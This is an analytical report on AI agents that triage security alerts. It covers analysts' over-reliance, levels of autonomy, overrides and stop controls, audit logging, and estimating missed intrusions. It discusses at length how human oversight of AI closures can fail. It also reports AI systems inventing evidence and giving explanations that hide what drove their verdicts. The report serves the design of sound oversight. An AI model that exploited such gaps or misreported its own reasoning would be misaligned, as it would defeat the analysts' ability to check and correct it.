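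Hiding the wrong predictions therefore did not reduce the extra missed treatments, though it did return unnecessary treatment to its normal level. The clinicians had confirmed that they understood the message, but some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had.

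A SOC could easily make the same mistake by sending reviewers a separate queue of only closed alerts, which would let them guess the hidden verdict. Mixing closed alerts with flagged ones in random order would avoid this, provided the screen gives no other clue. The control group in Microsoft's trial didn't know that an agent was involved, so reviewers who do know may not match its 83% catch rate.

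A less drastic option is to show the evidence without a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tests an assistant that selects relevant facts about an intrusion alert and shows evidence for and against each type of attack. Thirteen people, nearly all without experience of intrusion detection, classified four alerts with all the data and four with the selected data. They got 34 of 52 right (65.4%) with all the data and 45 of 52 (86.5%) with the selected data. On the alerts that represented missed attacks, however, correct answers rose only from 11 of 13 to 12. The assistant could also leave out a fact that matters when it selects what to show.

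### Practitioners' concerns

People who work in SOCs worry about the same kind of error. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. Participants rated five risks of using language models, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks.

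A few practitioners admitted that they don't always check a model's output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, growing familiarity with the tool and feeling less responsible for decisions they share with software. One SOC manager predicted that staff who see the tool work well will eventually skip the review "because it's easier, right?" and then keep skipping it. That habit would be hard to reproduce in a single session like Microsoft's, in which analysts were new to the agent and knew that someone would score their answers.

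Many practitioners wanted the model to give its reasoning and sources so they could check them, but one engineer warned that a model can produce a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer. Microsoft's trial can't show whether explanations help reviewers, because the Aware group saw the verdict and the explanation together. Most practitioners wanted models to err towards false alarms, with people making the final check. That would reduce wrong downgrades but add to the workload that leads people to skip reviews.

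The interviews help explain why reviews might fail, but they don't measure how often. The researchers chose the five risks, and many of the concerns were about future use. Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated how carefully they check, so skipped reviews could be more common than the few admissions suggest.

### An AI companion in a university SOC

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) observed analysts using AI on real alerts. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a large university's SOC and built a "companion" that investigates an alert and drafts a report. An analyst then decides how to close the ticket. From late April to the end of July 2026, six experienced analysts used the companion on 108 tickets they chose.

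The published totals are enough to work out how the companion's draft verdicts compare with the analysts' final ones.

| Companion's draft | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

In all seven outright disagreements, the companion labeled the alert malicious and the analyst labeled it benign. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear AI error, because the companion found a malware name in the alert's background links and reported the malware as present on the computer. The other six were judgment calls, and in four of them the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

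Analysts changed the verdict on 36 tickets, and 34 of those changes were downgrades. Fifteen concerned the same alert, for a Cloudflare service that gives outsiders access to a machine inside the network. The companion was uncertain, but the analysts knew that students often use the service and closed the tickets as benign. They were probably right, but attackers also use the service, and an analyst who always closes this alert would miss them.

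Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much, and there is some support for this. On 12 tickets, analysts found details by hand after the AI companion's searches had returned nothing, which is when AI agents often dismiss real attacks. One analyst also asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the companion had invented it.

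These examples come from conditions that favoured careful review. The SOC's managers gave access only to experienced staff, who had reason to be careful because they used an unofficial tool at their own risk. Even so, one analyst said near the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," and analysts sent the companion no further message on 91 of the 108 tickets.

The study also provides no evidence that analysts would catch a wrong downgrade. They accepted all 38 benign drafts, and no independent expert checked whether those drafts were correct. All 38 may well have been correct, which would have left the analysts no wrong downgrade to catch. At NCSA, about one alert in 13,000 comes from a successful attack, so there was almost certainly none among the 38.

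## Which downgrades may the system make alone, and who can override it?

A triage system can reasonably close an alert alone if it has been accurate on that kind of alert at that organization, the affected machine isn't critical, and it has found positive evidence that the activity is harmless. A person should approve closures on critical systems and all new suppression rules, because those rules also affect future alerts. Any analyst should be able to escalate an alert that the system has downgraded, and the system should not be able to downgrade an alert that a person has escalated. There is little direct evidence on how many intrusions these limits prevent, so the case for each limit depends on the failure it addresses and the burden it adds.

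### Four levels of authority

A SOC can give software four levels of authority over a downgrade. An important difference between them is what happens if no one responds.

| Level | What happens to an alert the system judges harmless | If no one responds |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend only | A person sees the suggested verdict and does the closing | The alert stays open |
| Act after approval | The system prepares the closure and carries it out once a person agrees | The alert stays open |
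| Act subject to veto | The system closes the alert unless a person stops it | The alert closes |
| Act alone | The system closes the alert, and people may find out later | The alert closes |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers generative models in software security, has similar levels. Its approval rules require a person to see the evidence and form a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. Otherwise approval can become a formality, since reviewers tend to accept benign verdicts.

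A veto is of little use when a system closes many alerts. A system that closes 8,160 alerts a day closes one about every 11 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check. The SOC would have to delay closures and group similar ones to give people a real chance to object.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, defines a system's authority by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision, regardless of the model's size or the number of agents. By this definition, a product sold as an assistant acts alone if it closes alerts before anyone sees them.

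Designers often give software more freedom when an action is reversible. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a research system for SOCs that gathers data on its own and takes reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, after a second agent has checked the reasoning. More drastic actions need an analyst's approval. Closing an alert is only partly reversible, because an intruder can keep working until someone reopens it. A wrongly closed alert may also go unnoticed, whereas a user who loses access to an inbox will complain.

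### The trusted-autonomy framework

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose five levels, from fully manual work (Level 0) to minimal human oversight (Level 4). They calculate autonomy A from the complexity C of the task, its risk R and the trust T that analysts place in the system, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

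A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how heavily complexity and risk count. Trust is a weighted average of the system's explainability, past performance and certainty. Human involvement is 1 − A.

The formula sensibly raises autonomy with trust and lowers it with risk, but enough trust can cancel out almost any risk. If both weights are 0.5, a simple task (C = 0.2) with the maximum risk (R = 1) and high trust (T = 0.9) gets an autonomy of 0.94, which is Level 4. Trust can also be misplaced, because a system that gives persuasive explanations and is very certain scores well on two of the three parts of trust even if it misses attacks. The third part, past performance, will also look good if nobody checks the alerts the system closed.

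Mohsin and colleagues tested the framework in war games on a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. Four attackers faced ten defenders, who used CyberAlly, an assistant built on an OpenAI language model. The attackers tried to falsify readings from depth sensors, disrupt a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and interfere with autonomous trains. CyberAlly sorted alerts, retrieved logs, suggested responses and opened tickets. At first, analysts checked everything it flagged. They gradually gave it more autonomy, and by the final scenario it handled most routine work alone.

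False positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. Mohsin and colleagues report no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or differences between exercises.

The CyberAlly paper also doesn't report how many attacks the assistant missed. This matters because CyberAlly archived alerts it classified as benign and sent only the others for joint review. Suppose analysts originally saw 70 false alarms and 30 attack alerts. A filter that removed 54 false alarms would leave 16 false alarms and 30 attack alerts, so about 35% of the remaining alerts would be false. A worse filter that removed 59 false alarms and ten attack alerts would leave 11 false alarms and 20 attack alerts, and the false share would still be about 35%. The trial suggests that such an assistant can save time, but it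 can't show whether the assistant should close alerts alone.

### Limits and what they cost

A severity floor prevents the system from closing certain alerts or ranking them below a set level. The SOC might apply one to critical machines, such as the server that manages logins, and to named detections, such as the theft of administrator passwords. However much people trust the system, the floor protects against a confident but wrong verdict where a miss would do the most damage. If 3% of 10,000 daily alerts fall under the floor and each takes ten minutes to review, analysts spend 50 hours a day on them. The floor also requires an up-to-date list of critical machines, and it does little to catch an intruder who is still on an ordinary laptop.

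Caps on closures per hour are meant to contain a sudden failure, such as a faulty update that makes the system dismiss everything. A single overall cap may not stop such a failure. A system that normally closes 81.6% of 10,000 alerts a day closes 340 an hour. If it began to close every alert, the rate would rise only to 417, and a cap of 500 would never take effect. Separate caps for each detection rule would work better, as would a warning when the share of escalated alerts drops sharply. Caps create the most work when a misconfigured rule fires thousands of times and people have to handle the alerts above the cap. Attackers could also deliberately set off harmless alerts to use up the cap and swamp the analysts.

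Suppression rules should expire because the facts behind them can change. If a customer had written an exception for 3CX on the day of installation, a three-day limit would have ended it before the malware's seven-day wait was over, but a 30-day limit would not have. Short limits create more work, and busy analysts may renew rules without reviewing them. Even with a 30-day limit, 600 rules require an average of 20 renewals a day. Requiring a second approver guards against careless colleagues and against an intruder who controls one analyst's account. It also slows urgent changes, and it might not have helped with 3CX, because many people made the same mistake.

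AI agents tend to treat an empty search as a sign of safety, and a rule that escalates alerts when evidence is missing addresses this. But escalating after every empty search would escalate too many harmless alerts. In the main test in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, AIDA averaged 1.17 empty searches per alert, or about 1,459 in total. It made at most five searches per alert, and only ten attack alerts had an empty one, so at least 282 of the 1,022 harmless alerts (28%) must have had one. A narrower rule would escalate an alert if a required search fails, if the machine has stopped sending logs, or if the system can't confirm the fact that would make the activity harmless.

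Before any of this, a SOC can run a trial period in which the system records its verdicts but doesn't apply them. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which covers controls on companies' AI agents in general, recommends four stages:

1. Log what the agent does without blocking anything.
2. Compute decisions without enforcing them, and have reviewers examine where they differ from current practice.
3. Enforce decisions only for well-understood kinds of action.
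4. Expand once the team understands the disagreements, the review workload and how incidents play out.

*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for AI-written log searches, with replays of past incidents and staged attacks before the live pilot. The SOC manager sets the criteria for a successful pilot, and the chief information security officer or another executive approves production use. Staged attacks are important because real ones are rare. NCSA had three known successful attacks in about 20 months of alerts, so a 30-day trial there would probably have contained none. The main drawback of a trial is that it saves no time, because analysts still have to handle every alert. They should do so without seeing the system's verdicts, so that their decisions remain an independent check.

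Finally, a stop control returns new alerts to the human queue if the system starts to fail. Stopping a system that closes 8,160 alerts a day would add 1,360 hours of work a day, at ten minutes per alert. No normal team could do that much work, so the SOC needs a simple backup ranking to decide which alerts to read first. The stop control also does not reopen alerts that the system has already closed, so someone has to find and reopen those separately.

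### What customers can control in three products

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent has the most authority by default of the three products compared here, because it closes alerts without approval when it classifies them as false alarms. According to CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, the company's prebuilt agents provide only information and recommendations unless a customer configures them to do more. With Google's agent, the customer's playbook (a set of automated steps) determines what happens after a verdict. In an example from Google's *Agentic Automation*, the playbook closes high-confidence false positives and sends less certain ones to an analyst.

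| | Microsoft | CrowdStrike | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers can set | Alert types the agent handles, and its permissions | Which actions run alone or need approval, and under what conditions | Which alerts the agent investigates, and what each verdict triggers |
| What they can reverse | An alert's classification, and lessons from feedback | Changes to an agent, by returning to an earlier version | An analyst can re-run an investigation |
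| What they can switch off | The whole agent or individual alert types | Automation of individual actions | Automatic investigation |

Microsoft's documentation describes no cap on closures per hour, no severity floor for critical machines and no mode that records verdicts without acting on them. A customer can exclude a type of alert, but the exclusion applies to every machine. Microsoft also has customers disable older rules that automatically close the alerts meant for the agent. If those rules stay off while the agent is paused, analysts could face a longer queue than they had before the customer installed it.

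Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* lists filters that can exclude particular detection rules or users from automatic investigation. Customers could use them to prevent alerts from chosen detections from being closed automatically, provided the playbook has no other way to close those alerts. The filters can't exclude machines by name, so customers would have to protect critical servers in some other way. If the agent fails or can't handle an alert, the playbook can stop or skip that step. Neither setting assigns the alert to an analyst, so the customer should add a step that does. Splunk also lets customers turn its triage agent on or off for certain detections.

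CrowdStrike's marketing describes a less cautious system than its list of defaults does. CrowdStrike said in a press release that the triage feature filters out false positives and closes low-risk alerts. Both descriptions can be true if customers turn on automatic closure, but a buyer should check the settings. CrowdStrike also offers caps on the credits its agents can consume, but these are not designed to limit closures.

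### Who can override the system, and what it learns

Escalating one alert takes a few minutes, so every analyst should be able to do it. Fewer people should be able to lower a floor or approve a suppression rule, because those changes affect many alerts. The stop control also affects many alerts, but someone on duty should always be able to use it, because an unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than leaving a faulty system running.

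With Microsoft's agent, analysts can change a verdict, but only a Security Administrator can pause or remove the agent. A night shift without an administrator could therefore correct individual verdicts but not stop the agent from making the same mistake again.

Whether the system can reverse a person's decision depends on what triggers it. Microsoft's agent starts when a new alert appears and does not triage resolved alerts, so an analyst's closure should stand. Google's agent can investigate the same alert more than once, so a customer should make sure that a later benign verdict can't close an alert that an analyst has already escalated. Reopening a closed alert is less risky, and the system should be able to bring one back to someone's attention if new evidence appears.

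An analyst who overrides Microsoft's agent writes a reason and can choose whether the agent learns from it. This option currently works only for email alerts. If the analyst chooses it, the agent turns the reason into a lesson, and the analyst can check the wording before saving it. The agent then uses the lesson as evidence when it judges similar emails.

A lesson that certain emails are harmless is like a mild suppression rule, because it can affect many future alerts. Microsoft mentions neither an expiry date nor a second approver for such lessons. Microsoft's *Manage Security Copilot agents* recommends reviewing an agent's stored feedback when it becomes outdated or has unintended effects. Only a Security Administrator can reject the triage agent's lessons, and only one at a time. The agent also doesn't accept feedback that conflicts with an earlier lesson, so an analyst who wants to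 correct a colleague's mistake may need an administrator to reject the old lesson first.

Feedback can also make the agent less cautious over time. If analysts see only escalated alerts, most of their feedback will teach it to dismiss more. Even in the university SOC, where analysts also saw alerts the AI companion had drafted as benign, nearly all their changes were downgrades. To get feedback that teaches the agent to escalate more, a SOC has to review some closed alerts or stage attacks.

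### A workload of 307 hours a day

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, escalates 18.4% of them and spends ten minutes on each:

10,000 × 0.184 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 307 hours.

This would take 38 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day, or about 54 employees working five-day weeks. Reviewing all 10,000 alerts would take 208 analysts a day, working a total of 1,667 hours.

The 18.4% is AIDA's escalation rate in its main test, where 18.0% of the alerts came from an attack. In its second test, where 5.9% of the alerts came from attacks, it escalated 6.2%. If nearly all alerts were harmless and AIDA made false alarms at the same rate as in the main test, it would escalate about 1.2%. Failed attacks could raise that share.

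Estimates of the time per alert also vary. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity alert. CrowdStrike (2025) assumes five minutes. Google says a typical manual analysis takes 30 minutes, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. The table shows the analyst hours needed per day for each combination.

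| Share of 10,000 alerts escalated | 5 minutes each | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.4% | 153 | 307 | 613 | 920 |
| 6.2% | 52 | 103 | 207 | 310 |
| 1.2% | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Vendors make most of the case for more autonomy, and their figures are mainly about time. CrowdStrike says its triage feature saves customers more than 40 hours a week on average. It calculates this by multiplying the number of alerts the feature handles by five minutes, which implies about 480 alerts a week. The calculation assumes analysts no longer spend any time on those alerts. Google says its agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts, but that figure does not show how many of its verdicts were correct.

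*I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a Help Net Security commentary on behalf of the vendor Exaforce, argues that without AI, alerts will go uninvestigated while attackers get faster. It recommends having the system start with suggestions and giving it more autonomy as it proves reliable. It also advises buyers to ask whether the system pauses an action or proceeds when data is missing, which is a useful question for any vendor.

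Aubley (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI Defense* that autonomous AI lets defenders detect and fix threats at machine speed. CrowdStrike reports that the fastest criminal intruders in 2025 began to spread through a network within 27 seconds. This is a good reason to let software isolate an infected machine or escalate an alert immediately, but a weak reason to let it close alerts. The benefit of closing alerts automatically is that it frees analysts' time, since closing a harmless alert sooner doesn't stop an attacker.

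Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the 3CX attack to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence for fast verdicts before they close alerts. Ndichu and colleagues recommend suppressing as many alerts as possible within a fixed limit on missed attacks, which they say is typically below 2% in production systems. AACT's estimated miss rate of 1.36% would meet that limit, but AIDA's 3.1% would not. *VeriWeave Govern* warns that too much human review can also be unsafe, because people sent too many low-risk cases can start approving them mechanically or bypassing the controls. It recommends tracking reviewers' workload.

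The best argument for some autonomy, which doesn't depend on vendors' figures, is that analysts can't review every alert. A team of nine, like NCSA's, has at most 72 analyst hours a day, enough to review 432 of the 10,000 alerts at ten minutes each. Without automation, the other 9,568 would go unread, which is hardly safer than letting software close them.

The escalation rate determines whether the team also has time for tight limits. At 1.2%, reviewing escalated alerts would take 20 hours and reviewing a floor covering 3% of alerts would take another 50, leaving two hours for everything else. At 18.4%, the team couldn't read a quarter of the escalated alerts. Such a team should choose a floor small enough to review in full every day, and use better detection rules and grouping to reduce the rest of the queue.

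## What must be recorded and kept so that a downgrade can be checked and undone?

To check a downgrade, an auditor needs a record of the data the triage system received, the searches it ran, the versions of the model, instructions and rules it used, and the actions it took. Neither the model's explanation nor a rerun can replace this record, because the explanation may leave out what led to the verdict and the rerun may produce a different one. Undoing a downgrade also requires the original telemetry, which organizations often delete after 90 days, while some intruders go unnoticed for more than a year.

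### A sample record

The table shows an invented record of an alert that was closed automatically. An account used for backups had created a scheduled task (a program set to run at a chosen time) on a file server. Backup software routinely creates such tasks, and so do intruders who want their malware to keep running.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A-48213: account svc-backup created a scheduled task on file server FS-07 (detection rule 311, version 4) | What set off the alert, and under which version of the rule |
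| Times (UTC) | 2 September 2026: task 02:14:07, alert 02:14:31, closure 02:15:20 | The order of events, and what the system could have known when it decided |
| Severity | High, changed to Informational | How far the severity fell, and whether that broke a severity floor |
| Action | Closed as benign, without approval | The kind of downgrade, and whether the system had the authority for it |
| Model | The provider's exact version number, with settings | Which other closures came from the same version |
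| Prompt | Version 37, with the full text on file | What instructions the model had |
| Lesson applied | Lesson 88: "Backup jobs on file servers are expected" | Whether earlier feedback may have influenced the verdict |
| Closing rule | Policy 12, version 3: close if the chance of an attack is below 0.1%. Score: 0.04% | Whether the system broke its rule or the rule was faulty |
| Search 1 | Planned work on FS-07, 00:00–04:00: one record | What the system looked for and found |
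| Search 2 | Logins by svc-backup, previous 24 hours: no records | Whether logs were missing or the search was wrong |
| Search 3 | Programs started on FS-07, 02:00–02:30: failed (timeout) | Which questions the system never answered |
| Evidence returned | Copy of the calendar entry: "Nightly backup, 02:00" | What could support the verdict, even after the original is gone |
| Stated reason | "The task belongs to the nightly backup. No other unusual activity on the server." | Which claims to compare with the evidence |
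| Human action | None | Whether anyone reviewed, approved or changed the decision |

This record shows that the closure was unjustified, whether or not there was an attack. The calendar entry shows that a backup was due, but not that the backup created the task. The second search found no logins. An account normally has to log in before it can create a task, so the logs were probably incomplete or the search was wrong. The third search failed, so there was no basis for the claim that nothing else unusual happened on the server. An auditor who had only the verdict and the stated reason could not have found these problems.

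The program that runs the searches should log them, as AIDA's does in its ledger, because a model's account of its searches could be wrong. If a person had acted on this alert, the last field would record their name, the time, the change they made, and whether they had already seen the system's verdict.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar record for AI agents in general. Its list includes inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results, and reasoning traces that show rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information.

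### What existing standards cover

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security records. Tenzir's *Incident Finding*, a reference page from a security data company, lists its fields for opening, updating and closing incidents. Separate fields hold the vendor's original severity and the value a customer sets later. The verdict can be "Insufficient Data", so a system that lacks evidence doesn't have to label an alert benign. Other fields hold a comment, the person assigned, and the raw data with a hash, which is a short code that changes if the data change. But the format recommends a verdict without requiring one, and the comment and raw data are optional, so an incident can be closed with no recorded reason and still comply.

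OCSF version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added fields for AI operations, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. These fields don't cover everything in the sample record. The fields for a model's messages, listed in lmodel's *MessageContext*, include a session identifier and token counts, but not the text or version of the prompt. lmodel's *ai_model* shows that the field for the model applies to records of API calls, database activity and running programs, but not to the incident records that hold verdicts. A SOC that uses OCSF should therefore log each model call separately and put the same identifier in the call's record and the incident record.

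NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, known as SP 800-53, is the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls. It was not written specifically for AI triage, but several controls fit:

- AU-3 calls for records that show what happened, when and where, the source, the outcome, and who or what was involved. A failed search is an outcome, so it belongs in the record.
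- AU-5 calls for a warning when logging fails, and a stricter version shuts down some or all of the system. A triage system could similarly stop closing alerts whenever it can't write the record.
- AU-7 says that tools for summarizing records must not alter the original content or time order. A language model's summary can therefore accompany the originals but not replace them.
- AU-8 calls for timestamps in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) or with a known offset from it.

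Timestamps are a common weakness. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian commentary on AI investigators in SOCs, describes servers with slow clocks and others that log local time without a time zone. An AI system working from such records can put events in a convincing but wrong order.

### Stated reasons and evidence

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes several studies in which language models' explanations left out what had influenced their answers. In one, reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly affected their answers. Similarly, the model in the sample record might have closed the alert because of lesson 88, even though the reason it gave was the backup.

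A stated reason is most useful when it contains something an auditor can check. In the tests by Eilertsen and colleagues, one model justified a "malicious" verdict by citing 286 failed logins, which anyone with the logs can count. If the count matches, the statement is true, but the failed logins may not have determined the verdict.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes stricter checks for alerts about possible money laundering. The model may cite only evidence the system has retrieved. A verifier checks the citations, numbers and dates, and the record lists what remains unknown. The system also makes small changes to the facts behind the stated reason and tests whether the verdict changes as expected. For the sample alert, an auditor could remove the calendar entry and run the model again. If the model still closed the alert, the backup was probably not the real basis for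 its verdict.

### Why a rerun may give a different verdict

One rerun is not enough for such a test, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same alert. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes several causes. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, often by a weighted random choice. One different token can change a search, which can change the evidence found and the verdict.

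Turning off the random choice of tokens doesn't remove all the variation in a model's output. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and a different batch size can slightly change the arithmetic, which can change the chosen token when two are almost equally likely. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model. An agent that searches live data may get different results a month later, because some logs have expired or arrived late.

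*MARS* (2026) measured this variation with three language models that judged 59 program files as malware or harmless, ten times each. Depending on the model, method and type of file, between 36.7% and 93.1% of files received the same verdict in all ten runs. The range was 53.3% to 100% when counting only whether the verdict would raise an alert. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), an agent checked the same code for bugs ten times. It called 509 of 8,115 suspected bugs (6.3%) real in some runs and false positives in others. Neither experiment used SOC alerts, so the rates for those may differ.

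A rerun can therefore hide a mistake the model made in the original run, or show one it didn't make. If a model wrongly closes a certain alert in four out of ten runs, a single rerun will escalate it 60% of the time, and the auditor may conclude that somebody has since fixed the fault. The auditor can use repeated runs to estimate how often a version makes the mistake, but not to find out what happened in the original run.

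Exact reruns are possible under controlled conditions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got identical outputs from an open model in 1,000 runs. In the company's speed test, the method took about 60% longer than ordinary processing. To rerun a downgrade decision this way, a SOC would also have to run its own copy of the model and save everything the agent had retrieved.

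Another option is to separate the model's observations from the verdict. In one version of *MARS*, the model only lists claims about a file, such as a suspicious capability, and a fixed formula turns them into a score. The researchers could later recompute all 9,456 verdicts exactly from the saved claims and rule results, including 2,366 from two models that the provider had withdrawn. They could also apply a different formula to the same claims. But all six models in the main comparison were more accurate, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points, when they decided the verdict directly. For most SOCs, that is probably too much accuracy to give up for easier audits, so saving the evidence and the original verdict is the better choice.

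### Who can change the record

An intruder who takes over a triage system could make it close alerts and then erase the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes append-only storage, which accepts new records but no changes to old ones, and hash chains. Each record in a hash chain contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old record breaks the link to the next. Someone who controls the whole store could rebuild the chain, so the SOC should regularly save the latest hash somewhere else. A hash chain also can't reveal that a record was false when the system wrote it.

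Permissions matter as much as the storage format. NIST has controls that support each of these limits:

- The triage system can add records but can't edit or delete them.
- The records are on a separate system, and the people who manage access to the triage system don't manage the audit log.
- Analysts and most administrators can only read the records.
- Two people must approve any deletion.

Complete records create a privacy risk because they may contain personal data from emails and logs, and a single store of them is an attractive target for attackers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends encrypting sensitive fields and limiting who may read them and for what purpose.

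Records are harder to safeguard when an outside company runs the SOC, because the company under review also holds the evidence. Rapid7 says its customers can see which inputs were relevant when its AI closed an alert. This helps customers question a single closure, but Rapid7's description doesn't include prompt versions, failed searches or how long the records are kept.

A customer should ask for the full records to be copied continuously to storage that the provider can't alter. The contract should also guarantee access to the records after it ends and let the customer request the records of every alert that a given version or rule closed. A provider that considers its prompts secret could give the customer a hash of each version and show the text to an independent auditor if there is a dispute.

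### Undoing a wrong closure

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a business partner finds the company's stolen files online, and investigators trace the theft to the file server in the sample record. Undoing the closure would involve five steps:

1. **Reopen the alert.** An analyst restores its High severity and takes charge of it. The correction goes into a new entry, so the original record stays intact.
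2. **Withdraw the faulty part.** The SOC disables lesson 88 before it does anything with other alerts, because the system might otherwise close them again for the same reason. If the fault is in the prompt or model, the SOC returns to an earlier version or sends the affected alerts to people.
3. **Find other alerts closed for the same reason.** Analysts should search by lesson, rule and version number, because a model may word the same reason differently each time.
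4. **Re-score them.** The corrected system ranks these alerts again, using the saved evidence and any logs that still exist. If a search failed and its logs are now gone, the alert should go to a person.
5. **Search for what the intruder did.** Investigators follow the account and the server forward from the alert, looking for new tasks, other machines, stolen passwords and copied files. They also look backward for the point of entry. This work should start immediately, alongside the other steps.

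The third step takes less work when the records are more detailed. A system that closes 8,160 alerts a day makes 734,400 closures in 90 days, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 122,400 hours. If the records show that lesson 88 influenced 5,400 of them, reviewing only those would take 900 hours. If the records also show that 600 of the 5,400 had an empty or failed search, analysts could review those first, in 100 hours.

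A classifier like Sophos's AACT may also have been trained on the wrong closures. The SOC would then need to correct the labels and retrain the classifier, or the same mistake could return even after the SOC has removed the rule that caused it.

### Which downgrades can be reversed

The table ranks the five kinds of downgrade from easiest to hardest to reverse.

| Downgrade | How to reverse it | What can prevent this |
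|---|---|---|
| Lower severity | Restore the original severity | The system has overwritten the old value |
| Closure | Reopen the alert and investigate | The logs around the alert have expired |
| Merging | Rebuild the separate alerts from raw logs | The raw logs have expired, or the merged alert doesn't identify them |
| Suppression | Remove the rule, then run the detection again on old telemetry | The telemetry has expired, or nobody knows when the rule was active |
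| Discarded telemetry | Start collecting it for the future | Past records never existed in storage |

Suppression is much easier to reverse if the system hides matching alerts but still stores them, because the SOC can then review the alerts without rebuilding them from telemetry. The SOC cannot recover telemetry it never stored, although another organization, such as an internet provider, may have logs that cover part of the gap.

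Reversing a downgrade, even when it is easy, restores the alert but doesn't undo what an intruder did in the meantime. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes groups that break in and then pass their access to others, such as ransomware gangs. The median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so Kutscher recommends treating routine malware alerts as high priority. Ransomware groups also delete backups, and a victim can't take back stolen data.

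### Retention and dwell time

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. In the example, the intruder entered on 2 September (day 0), and the company found out on 1 December (day 90). If the SOC keeps logs for 30 days, they go back only to 1 November (day 60), so the first 60 days are missing, including the break-in and the creation of the task. If the SOC takes another week to stop the automatic deletion, the logs will cover only 23 of the 90 days.

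The audit record would still help if the SOC had kept it longer than the logs. Investigators would know which account and server to examine, and that the closure was unjustified. They wouldn't know which programs ran on the server that night, because the search for them failed and the logs have since expired. They would probably have to treat the server and every password used on it as compromised.

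Kutscher reports a global median dwell time of 14 days in 2025, up from 11. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. Intruders using the malware BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. The table shows how much of an intrusion the logs would cover if the SOC stopped deleting them on the day of discovery.

| Dwell time | 30 days of logs | 90 days of logs | 365 days of logs |
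|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (overall median) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90 days (the example) | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 122 days (espionage median) | 25% | 74% | 100% |
| 400 days (BRICKSTORM) | 8% | 23% | 91% |

The missing part is always the beginning, which usually contains the entry point that the victim has to close. A median dwell time can also make short retention look safer than it is, since about half of intrusions last longer. Mandiant's figures cover only intrusions it investigated, so they exclude intrusions that nobody has found yet. Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days, while NIST's control on retention leaves the period to each organization.

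Keeping all telemetry for more than a year can be expensive, but audit records are small. If each record takes up 130 kilobytes (about 130,000 characters of text), 400 days of records at 8,160 closures a day would take up less than half a terabyte. A SOC that can't afford to keep all its telemetry that long can at least keep these records, with copies of the evidence, and the logs from its most important machines.

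Longer retention helps only with logs that the SOC collects. Mandiant links the rise in dwell time to intruders who hide on edge devices, such as routers and the gateways that employees use to connect from home. These devices typically lack standard telemetry and have little storage, so Kutscher recommends sending their logs to central long-term storage.

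## How can a team estimate the intrusions it has missed?

A team can't count its missed intrusions directly, because nobody looks at most closed alerts and a missed attack leaves the same record as a correct closure. It can estimate them by reviewing a random sample of closed alerts, staging attacks, searching old closures again when it learns of a threat, and comparing triage with an independent hunt for intruders. Random review gives an upper limit on the number of misses, and searching old closures gives a lower limit. The gap between the two is usually wide because real attacks are so rare among alerts.

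### Random review of closed alerts

In a random review, people reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts. They usually find no attacks. This doesn't prove that there were none, but it limits how common they are likely to be. If a share m of all closed alerts belongs to attacks, the chance that n randomly chosen closures include none is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when m is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on m. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and the same question applies to security reviews.

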